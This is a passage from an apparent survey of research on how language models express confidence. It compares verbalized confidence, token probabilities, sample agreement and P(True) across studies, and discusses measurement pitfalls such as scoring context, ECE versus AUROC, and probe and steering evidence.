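- answer frequency, the share of the ten responses that gave the same answer
- claim-conditioned probability, a score computed from token probabilities

For instruction-tuned models, verbalized confidence had no meaningful relation to accuracy. The models gave only a few different values, most of them high. Reasoning models did slightly better, and the verbalized confidence of OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed accuracy more closely on two difficult benchmarks, GPQA and the university-level SciBench.

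P(True) did not track correctness either, and for several models it was close to 1 for nearly every answer. Müller and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a model commits to a line of reasoning before it evaluates the result. Xiao and colleagues had found P(True) much more useful for Qwen3-32B, so it may not be this weak for all models and tasks.

Answer frequency was well calibrated and strongly related to correctness on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. On harder datasets, the models' answers varied more, so their confidence appropriately fell.

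However, the researchers presented each multiple-choice option separately, to avoid a preference for particular letters, and had the model reason about it and judge it correct or incorrect. With one right option out of four, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Results on this task may not carry over to ordinary multiple-choice questions, but answer frequency did well on the arithmetic questions too, where the model wrote its own answer.

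The experiment is also a poor test of token probabilities. Claim-conditioned probability uses a small model to judge which likely alternatives to each token agree with it in meaning and which contradict it. The token's score is the agreeing alternatives' share of the two groups' combined probability, and the response's score is the product of its token scores. In a response of hundreds of tokens, this product was practically zero whether or not the answer was right. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, but its inverse, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is. Their results therefore do not show whether the usual token confidence does better or worse than verbalized confidence on long answers.

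*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested token probabilities on long outputs by dividing the outputs into small parts. The researchers gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks with only one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices. A program could check every number in the result, and the researchers could compute a confidence for each number or row from the probabilities of its tokens.

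Scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. The calibration result is for recalibrated scores, so it does not show that the raw probabilities were accurate. Ranking was often poor for single numbers, even where it worked for whole rows.

Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues computed confidence from only the final answer's tokens, and reasoning may largely determine that answer before the model writes it. But in Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 results, reasoning mode raised the AUROC of token confidence, so the effect of reasoning depends on the task or on how researchers compute the score.

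### Which signal did best, and why the results differ

The table lists the best signal in each comparison. It includes ranking results on other measures where a study did not report AUROC.

| Comparison | Answers | Best calibration (ECE unless noted) | Best ranking (AUROC unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Short facts | Stated number with four guesses | Mixed, on a different measure |
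| Ni and colleagues | Short facts | Not measured | Token confidence in most cases, by correlation |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | A letter alone | ECE not reported; general overconfidence | Label probability |
| Michael and colleagues | Reasoning, then an answer | Stated number, often by a little | Not measured |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | A class label | Stated number with two guesses | Stated number with two guesses |
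| Tao and colleagues, 80 models | Short explanation and a letter | Hedging, on average | Hedging, on average |
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3 with sampling | Short explanation and a letter | Agreement among samples | Agreement among samples from 8B upward, hedging below |
| Müller and colleagues | Long reasoning | Answer frequency, from calibration plots | Answer frequency, from calibration plots |
| Amit and colleagues | Parts of long outputs | Token-based scores, after recalibration | Token-based scores |

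Answer length explains part of this pattern. Token probabilities ranked answers well when measured on the single token that carried the answer, such as the answer letter on a medical exam question. They did worse when averaged over an explanation, and their product over a long response was useless. But measuring only a few tokens does not guarantee good results. The label probability did worse than stated numbers in the classification test, and token-based scores often failed to separate right from wrong in the smallest parts of long outputs, such as single numbers in a matrix.

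Reasoning before the answer can make the final answer's token probabilities less useful, but separate samples can still give different answers. Agreement among samples worked well in the two comparisons where models explained or reasoned first, and poorly when Qwen3-32B only chose a label. The successful tests also used more samples, ten rather than four.

Stronger models' stated confidence tends to be more informative. In Tao and colleagues' results, its AUROC rose from 0.526 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.733 for the 30-billion-parameter one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time. For such models, almost any token-based score that varies with correctness will rank answers better than stated confidence does. Low capability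 does not fully explain the advantage of token probabilities, though, because GPT-4o's label probability also ranked medical answers much better than its stated confidence.

Task difficulty can affect which signal has the lower ECE. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables gave the true probabilities. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. The stated probabilities were thus too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A signal with generally lower values would have had an advantage on the hard questions, and one with higher values on the easy ones, even if neither was better at telling right answers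 from wrong.

Most of these studies differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only how they measured confidence, and this alone changed which signal looked better.

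## How measurement choices change the comparison

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer can have a different token confidence after a different prompt. Kim and Kang call the text before the answer the scoring context. In earlier comparisons, Ni and colleagues and Tao and colleagues measured token probabilities under a prompt that asked for both an answer and a confidence, while other researchers used a prompt that asked only for an answer. Kim and Kang tested whether this choice alone could change whether verbalized confidence or token probability looks better.

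### One answer in three contexts

The comparison covers five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from four datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU). Pairing each model with each dataset gives 20 settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The models saw no answer options and were instructed, with a prompt from Tian and colleagues, to give a short guess and the probability that it is correct.

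Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed. They inserted the same answer after three different texts. For each text, they computed the answer's token confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Scoring context | User's message | Start of the reply, before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The question, then "Answer:" | Nothing |
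| Answer slot | The question alone | "Answer:" |
| Generating prompt | The request for a guess and a probability, then the question | "Guess:" |

The models had written their answers only in the third context. The table below shows the averages over the 20 settings.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
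| Token confidence, answer slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, generating prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token confidence ranked answers much worse than verbalized confidence when it was measured after the bare question, but better when it was measured in the prompt that had generated the answers. Switching to the generating prompt raised its AUROC in all 20 settings. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the added context must have changed how token confidence ranked the answers.

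The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same after a bare question and in the generating prompt, because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the generating prompt. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so with these means, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.45 after a bare question and 0.13 in the generating prompt. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the minimums are 0.15 and 0.43. Accordingly, the generating prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below.

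To compare the two signals, Kim and Kang computed the gap between them for each metric M and context X:

$$g_X = M(\text{verbalized}) - M(\text{token, read in } X)$$

Moving from the bare question to the generating prompt changed the ECE gap by 0.287 on average, ignoring direction, compared with a gap of 0.304 after the bare question. The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, compared with an original size of 0.145. Under each metric, which signal was better changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals of the gap excluded zero in both contexts.

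Recalibration doesn't remove the effect of the prompt on token confidence. Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic curve to token confidences measured after a bare question, then applied it to confidences for the same answers measured in the generating prompt. The Brier score was 0.149 higher (worse) than with a curve fitted in the generating prompt. A confidence cut-off chosen in one context is likely to fail in another for the same reason.

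### Which part of the prompt causes the shift

The generating prompt differs from the answer slot in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the prompt's parts one at a time. The table shows the average AUROC of token confidence for the same answers.

| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
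| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The largest change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking when the reply started with "Guess:" and lowered AUROC slightly when it started with "Answer:". The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. The short-guess instruction added 0.173 in one column and 0.109 in the other, so Kim and Kang do not attribute a fixed share of the shift to any single element.

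This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence. The probability of starting with "Canberra" then depends largely on whether the model would reply in one word, which has little to do with whether Canberra is right. Telling the model to be brief removes much of this uncertainty about style.

Two baseline prompts that leave out confidence can lead to different conclusions. When Kim and Kang used the short-guess instruction as the baseline instead of the bare question, switching to the generating prompt changed the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no flip was statistically clear.

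Answers also tend to get higher token confidence in the prompt that produced them, because greedy decoding picked tokens that were probable there. To check whether this affects ranking, Kim and Kang used a second set of answers, which the models wrote under the short-guess instruction. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 for these answers in their own prompt, 0.730 in the prompt that asks for a probability, and 0.573 after a bare question. When a model scores its own answers, the natural choice is to measure token confidence in the prompt that produced them, which did much better than the bare question in both tests.

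The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B. It was usually small on multiple-choice questions, where the baseline prompt also asked for only a letter. Four of the five models had ECE shifts of 0.057 or less on these questions, but the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, had shifts of 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU.

In base models, the gap changed by 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and the AUROC of token confidence rose in only 9 of 20 settings. This weaker effect is consistent with the shift coming partly from the reply style that chat models learn. But the base models often ignored the requested format, so Kim and Kang discarded most answers from three of the five, including 88% of those from Ministral-3-8B. Those three models also had no chat format, so their contexts differed slightly.

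### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also tested what affects verbalized confidence by placing an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. When they supplied the model's own answer, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself has little effect.

The models stated only 0.056 more confidence on average in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones, which were wrong answers that another model had given to the same question. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Answers taken from unrelated questions received an average confidence of 0.183, so stated confidence does fall when an answer is obviously wrong.

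This test was hard because it included only questions for which another model had given a wrong answer. The models being tested had answered only 23.6% of these questions correctly, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling the correct answer from the wrong one. The result is therefore weaker evidence about easy questions.

The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. The main form also matched what the model would have written much more often. When the alternative form was used as the correct answer, plausible wrong answers received slightly more confidence than correct ones.

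When a model had answered a question wrongly, it assigned its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct answer, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The prompt did not identify who wrote the answers, so this difference may reflect agreement with the answer's content rather than a preference for the model's own work.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turned these results into a checklist. The last column gives an effect they measured for each item. For changes to the gap, it gives the average size of the change, regardless of whether the gap grew or shrank.

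| Item | What to report | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | In the generating prompt, its own answers scored 0.187 higher than answers from the short-guess instruction |
| Scored answer | Whether token confidence and the correctness label concern the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead changed the ECE gap by 0.224 in the generating prompt |
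| Scoring context | The full text before the answer, with chat formatting, and where the answer starts | The ECE gap changed by 0.287 |
| Token aggregation | The formula that combines token probabilities | Using only the first token changed the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and the answer format | Requiring an exact match changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after a bare question and 0.005 in the generating prompt |
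| Metrics | A ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE | The context with the lower ECE depended on accuracy |
| ECE estimator | The method and its bins | Other estimators changed the gap by 0.027 or less |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap | Of 13 apparent AUROC flips, 5 were not statistically clear |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording | Another correct wording changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

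Measuring token confidence by the probability of the reference answer is a mistake, but a tempting one because it improves the results. In the generating prompt, it raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference is the correct answer, so this measure shows whether the model assigns high probability to the correct answer. But no reference answer is available when someone uses a model to answer a new question.

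The two figures for the correctness rule differ because the rule's effect depends on whether confidence is above or below accuracy. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 on the three datasets where Kim and Kang tested it. After a bare question, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so stricter grading made token confidence look better calibrated and verbalized confidence look worse. In the generating prompt, both were already above accuracy, so both looked worse by about the same amount.

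Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published studies that compared verbalized confidence with another signal. The studies used 15 methods in all. The scoring context was explicit for 11 methods, and readers had to infer it for the other four. Seven methods came with code.

### Low ECE without useful confidence

An accurate model that is always confident can have a low ECE even though its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of their study of long answers, therefore shows calibration plots alongside ECE.

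Reporting AUROC as well reveals when a confidence score is constant, but it can miss another weakness. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a success rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each answer was correct with that probability.

| Simulated confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
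| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The question's success rate, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 or 1 at random, with 1 as likely as the success rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The second score does well on all three metrics without using the answer at all. Its AUROC follows from how success rates are distributed. Among right answers, a success rate of s has density 2s, because easy questions produce more of them. Among wrong answers, the density is 2(1 − s). The chance that a right answer has the higher score is then

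$$\int_0^1 2s\left(\int_0^s 2(1-t)\,dt\right)ds = \int_0^1 2s\,(2s - s^2)\,ds = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in Kim and Kang's main test but barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This may be partly because verbalized confidence tracks how hard a question is, which is also a possible explanation for P(IK).

### Tied confidences in accuracy-rejection curves

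An accuracy-rejection curve tracks a model's accuracy as a user rejects its least confident answers. When the model states only a few different confidence values, the curve has only a few measured points, and researchers must decide how to fill the gaps between them before they can compute the area under the curve.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. The user can only keep every answer, with an accuracy of 0.6, or reject every answer, which by convention counts as an accuracy of 1. A straight line between these two points has an area of 0.8 beneath it, even though the confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A step curve that stays at 0.6 until the next available cut-off has an area of 0.6.

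Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both areas for Qwen3-32B, averaged over their four classification datasets.

| Signal | Straight lines (rank) | Steps (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated number | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated number, with two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Mean of four stated numbers | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Label probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

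The stated number scored clearly higher than the label probability when the points on the curve were joined with straight lines, but slightly lower when they were joined with steps. The label probability takes so many different values that the area under its curve is the same with either method. With steps, agreement among samples scored not far above the 0.652 that random numbers scored. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, but found straight lines in the public code of several earlier studies.

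Step interpolation slightly understates the accuracy available to a user who is willing to reject some tied answers at random. Suppose 50 answers share a low confidence score and are 40% accurate, while another 50 share a high score and are 80% accurate. Rejecting half of the first group at random leaves 75 answers with an expected accuracy of about 67%. Step interpolation gives 60%, which is too low, and linear interpolation gives 70%, which is too high. Kim and Kang avoid both errors by averaging over random orderings of tied answers.

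### Rewording the question or the answer

Xia and colleagues tested how confidence scores respond to changes in language. They used 10 scoring methods and 11 models on factual questions, and measured three properties:

- **Robustness:** the score changes little when the prompt has a new wording but the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability:** the score is similar for answers that mean the same.
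- **Sensitivity:** the score differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

Most methods were robust and stable, but sensitivity was low. A method that always gave the same score would be perfectly robust and stable but have no sensitivity, so robustness and stability are of little value without sensitivity.

For one GPT-4o answer, stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how the model was asked for it. When the request for an answer was worded differently instead, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 and the sequence likelihood from 0.80 to 1.00. These ranges are not strictly comparable, because the requests for confidence also used different scales and sometimes asked for a phrase rather than a number.

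On a biology question, GPT-4o answered "ovary" in three wordings and named the fallopian tube in another answer:

| Signal | Three wordings of "ovary" | Fallopian tube |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.80, 0.44, 0.60 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95 |

P(True) changed with the meaning but not the wording, as a confidence score should. Sequence likelihood changed mostly with the wording, and verbalized confidence hardly changed. In an earlier version of the study, with nine models and five methods, only P(True) and sequence likelihood were more sensitive to meaning than a random baseline. P(True) also had the highest AUROC, but it was among the scores most affected by rewording the prompt.

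Sensitivity does not measure whether a score moves in the right direction. The formula uses absolute differences and no correctness labels, so a score that always favoured the wrong answer could be just as sensitive as one that favoured the right answer.

Xia and colleagues found that verbalized confidence was stable across wordings that the model itself had produced. Kim and Kang found that it depends on an answer's wording, but they supplied alternatives that the model would rarely have used, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

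### Testing an earlier comparison

Müller and colleagues compared four signals on long answers and found that answer frequency did best. Their comparison passes several of these tests. They generated and stored each response once, then applied every signal to the same responses, so differences between signals cannot come from differences in the answers. They computed the token-based score under the prompt that had produced the response. They also plotted the distribution of scores, which makes near-constant confidence easy to see.

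Token aggregation is the weakest part of the design, because the token-based score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA, so even if every token had a probability of 0.99, the score would be 0.056 for an average SVAMP response and nearly zero for an average GPQA response. Changing the aggregation had a modest effect on Kim and Kang's short answers, but at these lengths it could determine the result.

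One of the summary measures also suits some signals better than others. Müller and colleagues sorted answers into bins by confidence and correlated each bin's midpoint with its accuracy, giving every non-empty bin the same weight. If a model states 95% for 2,400 of 2,500 answers and the other 100 are spread over four other bins, those 100 answers supply four of the five points in the correlation. With 25 answers in each of the four bins, chance alone can move a bin's accuracy by about 0.1. This problem affects answer frequency less when its values are spread more evenly.

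The finding that answer frequency is well calibrated on these tasks still holds, because it is based on that signal's own plots and does not require a fair comparison with the others. Stated numbers and P(True) did poorly with the prompts the researchers used, but the researchers did not test other wordings. The paper's title suggests that token confidence fails in general, but the product score is not enough to show this for long answers. Other researchers would have to generate new responses to test the geometric mean, because Müller and colleagues released the confidence scores but not the 685,000 responses.

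## What a model's verbalized confidence reflects

If a model's stated confidence simply reflected its token probabilities, the two would rank answers in nearly the same order. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) tested this on five sets of multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Under the Hood*. They computed the label probability of the option the model chose. They then told the model that "a language model" had given this answer and asked it to rate its own certainty in the answer, using six phrases from "very certain" to "very uncertain".

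Verbalized confidence and token probabilities were only moderately correlated in GPT-4, the best model of the time, with a rank correlation between 0.35 and 0.47 depending on the question set. The correlation was 0.25 to 0.40 for a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and about zero for the oldest version.

Some mismatches between verbalized confidence and token probability make sense. For the question "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 gave "School" a label probability of 0.99 but responded that it was not certain. The label probability shows which option the model will pick. Expressing uncertainty is also reasonable, because a language model has no best friend.

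The agreement is also weak in later models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability across individual answers. The correlation was 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of model, task and prompt. Models and tasks with high token probabilities tend to have high stated confidence too, but the token probability of a single answer is a weak predictor of its stated confidence.

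Stated confidence agrees weakly with token probabilities, partly because the stated numbers cluster at a few high values. Adding cues such as approval or criticism to the prompt raised stated confidence without improving this agreement.

### Correctness and commitment

A weak correlation doesn't show what else the stated number contains. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested one possibility, the model's readiness to stand by its answer. The experiment had three steps:

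1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and states its confidence, either as one of ten phrases or as a number from 0 to 100.
3. In another call, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

The second prompt doesn't mention abstaining, and the third doesn't include the stated confidence, so the decision whether to abstain cannot be a reaction to the number the model wrote.

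Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B answered questions from MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. They did not reason before answering. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability of the chosen option's label, after temperature scaling fitted on separate questions with known answers.

For each signal, Kumaran computed two AUROCs on the same answers. One measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model kept from answers it withheld. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

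$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The table covers the eight combinations of model and question set. The median gap for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the stated confidence was 100 in over 98% of cases.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap, range | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
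| Stated number | 0.50 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Label probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

Verbalized confidence predicted what the model would do with an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The label probability predicted both about equally well.

The decision prompt included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions had no correct option. Removing the warning made the models abstain less (GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%), but the gaps for verbalized confidence remained.

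### Removing what the two signals share

The gap alone does not prove that verbalized confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose the confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 0.5. The confidence will then predict abstention perfectly, but it will predict correctness only as well as the noise allows.

Kumaran therefore fitted a straight line that predicts verbalized confidence V from the label probability L, and studied what was left over:

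$$V = \alpha + \beta L + \varepsilon$$

The residual ε is the part of the stated confidence that the label probability doesn't explain. If the line predicts 0.80 for an answer and the model states 0.95, the residual is 0.15.

Kumaran reasoned that if verbalized confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision. If verbalized confidence also contains a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness. The results fit the second account. For stated phrases, the residual's average AUROC was 0.66 for the decision and 0.47 (slightly below chance) for correctness.

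Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the label probability the part that verbalized confidence could explain. This residual had an average AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. Each signal therefore contained information about the decision that the other lacked, but only the label probability added information about correctness.

This argument assumes that the noise in an estimate of correctness affects the stated confidence but not the decision, so that the residual predicts neither outcome. But a model could misjudge an answer in the same way when it states its confidence and when it decides. For example, a model that overrates its knowledge of sport will state high confidence in its sports answers and also keep them, whether they are right or wrong. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, even though the stated confidence was an estimate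 of correctness. The experiment shows that verbalized confidence and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, which could be a readiness to commit or a consistent mistake.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the test with four models that reasoned before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode. The models answered questions from four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16.

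The contrast with token probabilities is less clear for these models. Kumaran had token probabilities for only seven combinations. For most of them, he interrupted the reasoning near its end and asked for the current answer, because the probabilities of the final answer were often close to 1. The resulting label probabilities predicted correctness only weakly, and verbalized confidence predicted it better in four of the seven combinations. The residual analysis is weaker evidence here because it needs a token-based signal that captures most of the model's information about correctness.

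### When the model forms its confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it could form an estimate while answering and use it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. In their prompt, the request for confidence came after the answer. A language model's hidden state at any token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the line break right after the answer could not reflect the request.

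One of their methods was steering, which adds a chosen direction v to a hidden state h while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, to the model's hidden states. The vector is the average difference between hidden states for answers with high and low stated confidence. Steering at the line break changed the confidence that the model later stated, and so did steering at the last token before the stated confidence. The effect peaked in earlier layers at the line break than at that last token, as one would expect if information moves from the line break to the later position. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

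They also copied the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Copying it from another high-confidence answer had much less effect.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model from using particular earlier tokens. When they cut off the last position's access to the question and answer, the first token of the stated confidence changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. When they cut off access to the line break after the answer, that token changed in about 21% of cases. They conclude that the model forms its confidence while answering, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. But the token usually stayed the same even with the line break blocked, so other routes must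 exist, and they call this one dominant rather than exclusive.

The stored information differs from the token probabilities. Six measures computed from the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while a probe on the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

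### What probes and steering can establish

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If the sum predicts correctness on new questions, the hidden state contains information about correctness, but the model may not use it. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, could read both correctness and stated confidence from positions where steering had no effect.

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but not what the direction represents. Answers with high and low stated confidence may also differ in topic or familiarity, and a direction computed from them will include those differences.

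Kumaran used both methods to study the decision to abstain. In Gemma 4, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before the decision prompt, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. The decision probe reached 0.68 at the end of the question, before the answer, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had an answer.

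The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This measure is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so its decisions depended little on correctness, and a probe that predicts them well would not be expected to resemble a correctness probe. However, Gemma 3's probes were also nearly perpendicular, even though its decisions depended more on correctness.

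For the steering test, Kumaran computed one direction from verbalized confidence and another from label probability. He then removed from the first the part that lay along the second:

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v_{\text{verbal}} - (v_{\text{verbal}} \cdot \hat{v}_{\text{label}})\,\hat{v}_{\text{label}}$$

Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the part of the direction specific to verbalized confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the part specific to label probability also changed the abstention rate, so the decision to abstain is sensitive to both. In Gemma 3, the directions for verbalized confidence and label probability were too similar to separate in this way.

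The steering test supports the idea that verbalized confidence and the decision depend on the same internal state. It cannot show whether that state represents a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, because either would affect the decision.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared how three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters internally represent accuracy and stated confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

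Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a confidence. The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give matching readings. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, yet their readings agree. In general, the covariance of two probes' readings is

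$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_c$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This can be large even when the probes w_a and w_c are perpendicular.

The two probes were also trained on different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence. Miao and Ungar then compared accuracy and confidence directions computed instead from differences between averages. The cosine similarity between these directions reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and state its confidence in the same response. Solving the problem in the same response therefore seems to interfere with the stated confidence.

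Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the number the model writes. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematical problems was 45% without steering, 18% with strong steering in one direction and 86% with strong steering in the other.

### Bets and searches

If a model's stated confidence reflects what it treats as likely, its other choices should agree with that confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025). They asked the models for the probability of future events, then showed them prediction-market prices and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.8 should bet on it at a market price of 0.6.

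Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and in some conditions the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. This was true both for stated probabilities and for probabilities read from tokens. The market price is evidence, so a model may reasonably revise its estimate after seeing it. But moving part of the way towards the price should shrink the bet, not reverse it.

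The models may have made some of these bets because they bet poorly, rather than because they disregarded their stated probabilities. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 when the price is 0.8 should bet against it, even though the event is more likely than not. A model that always backs the more likely outcome would bet on the event instead. Pal and colleagues first tested the models' betting skills with a fair coin, and most did well, but this test can't detect the mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

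In a second test, the models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues allowed each model its own threshold for being unsure and checked only whether it searched more often when its confidence was lower. Most models did, but the relationship was moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was practically absent. Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent, and the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across all the tests.

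These results are compatible with Kumaran's. His decision prompt, like his confidence prompt, asked about a specific answer, whereas a bet also requires the model to compare its estimate with a price. Verbalized confidence can predict one kind of decision fairly well without guiding all decisions.

### Answers attributed to a user

Stated confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own or as the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open chat models the same answers to MMLU questions, both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. They did this for all four options of each question, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model had not chosen.

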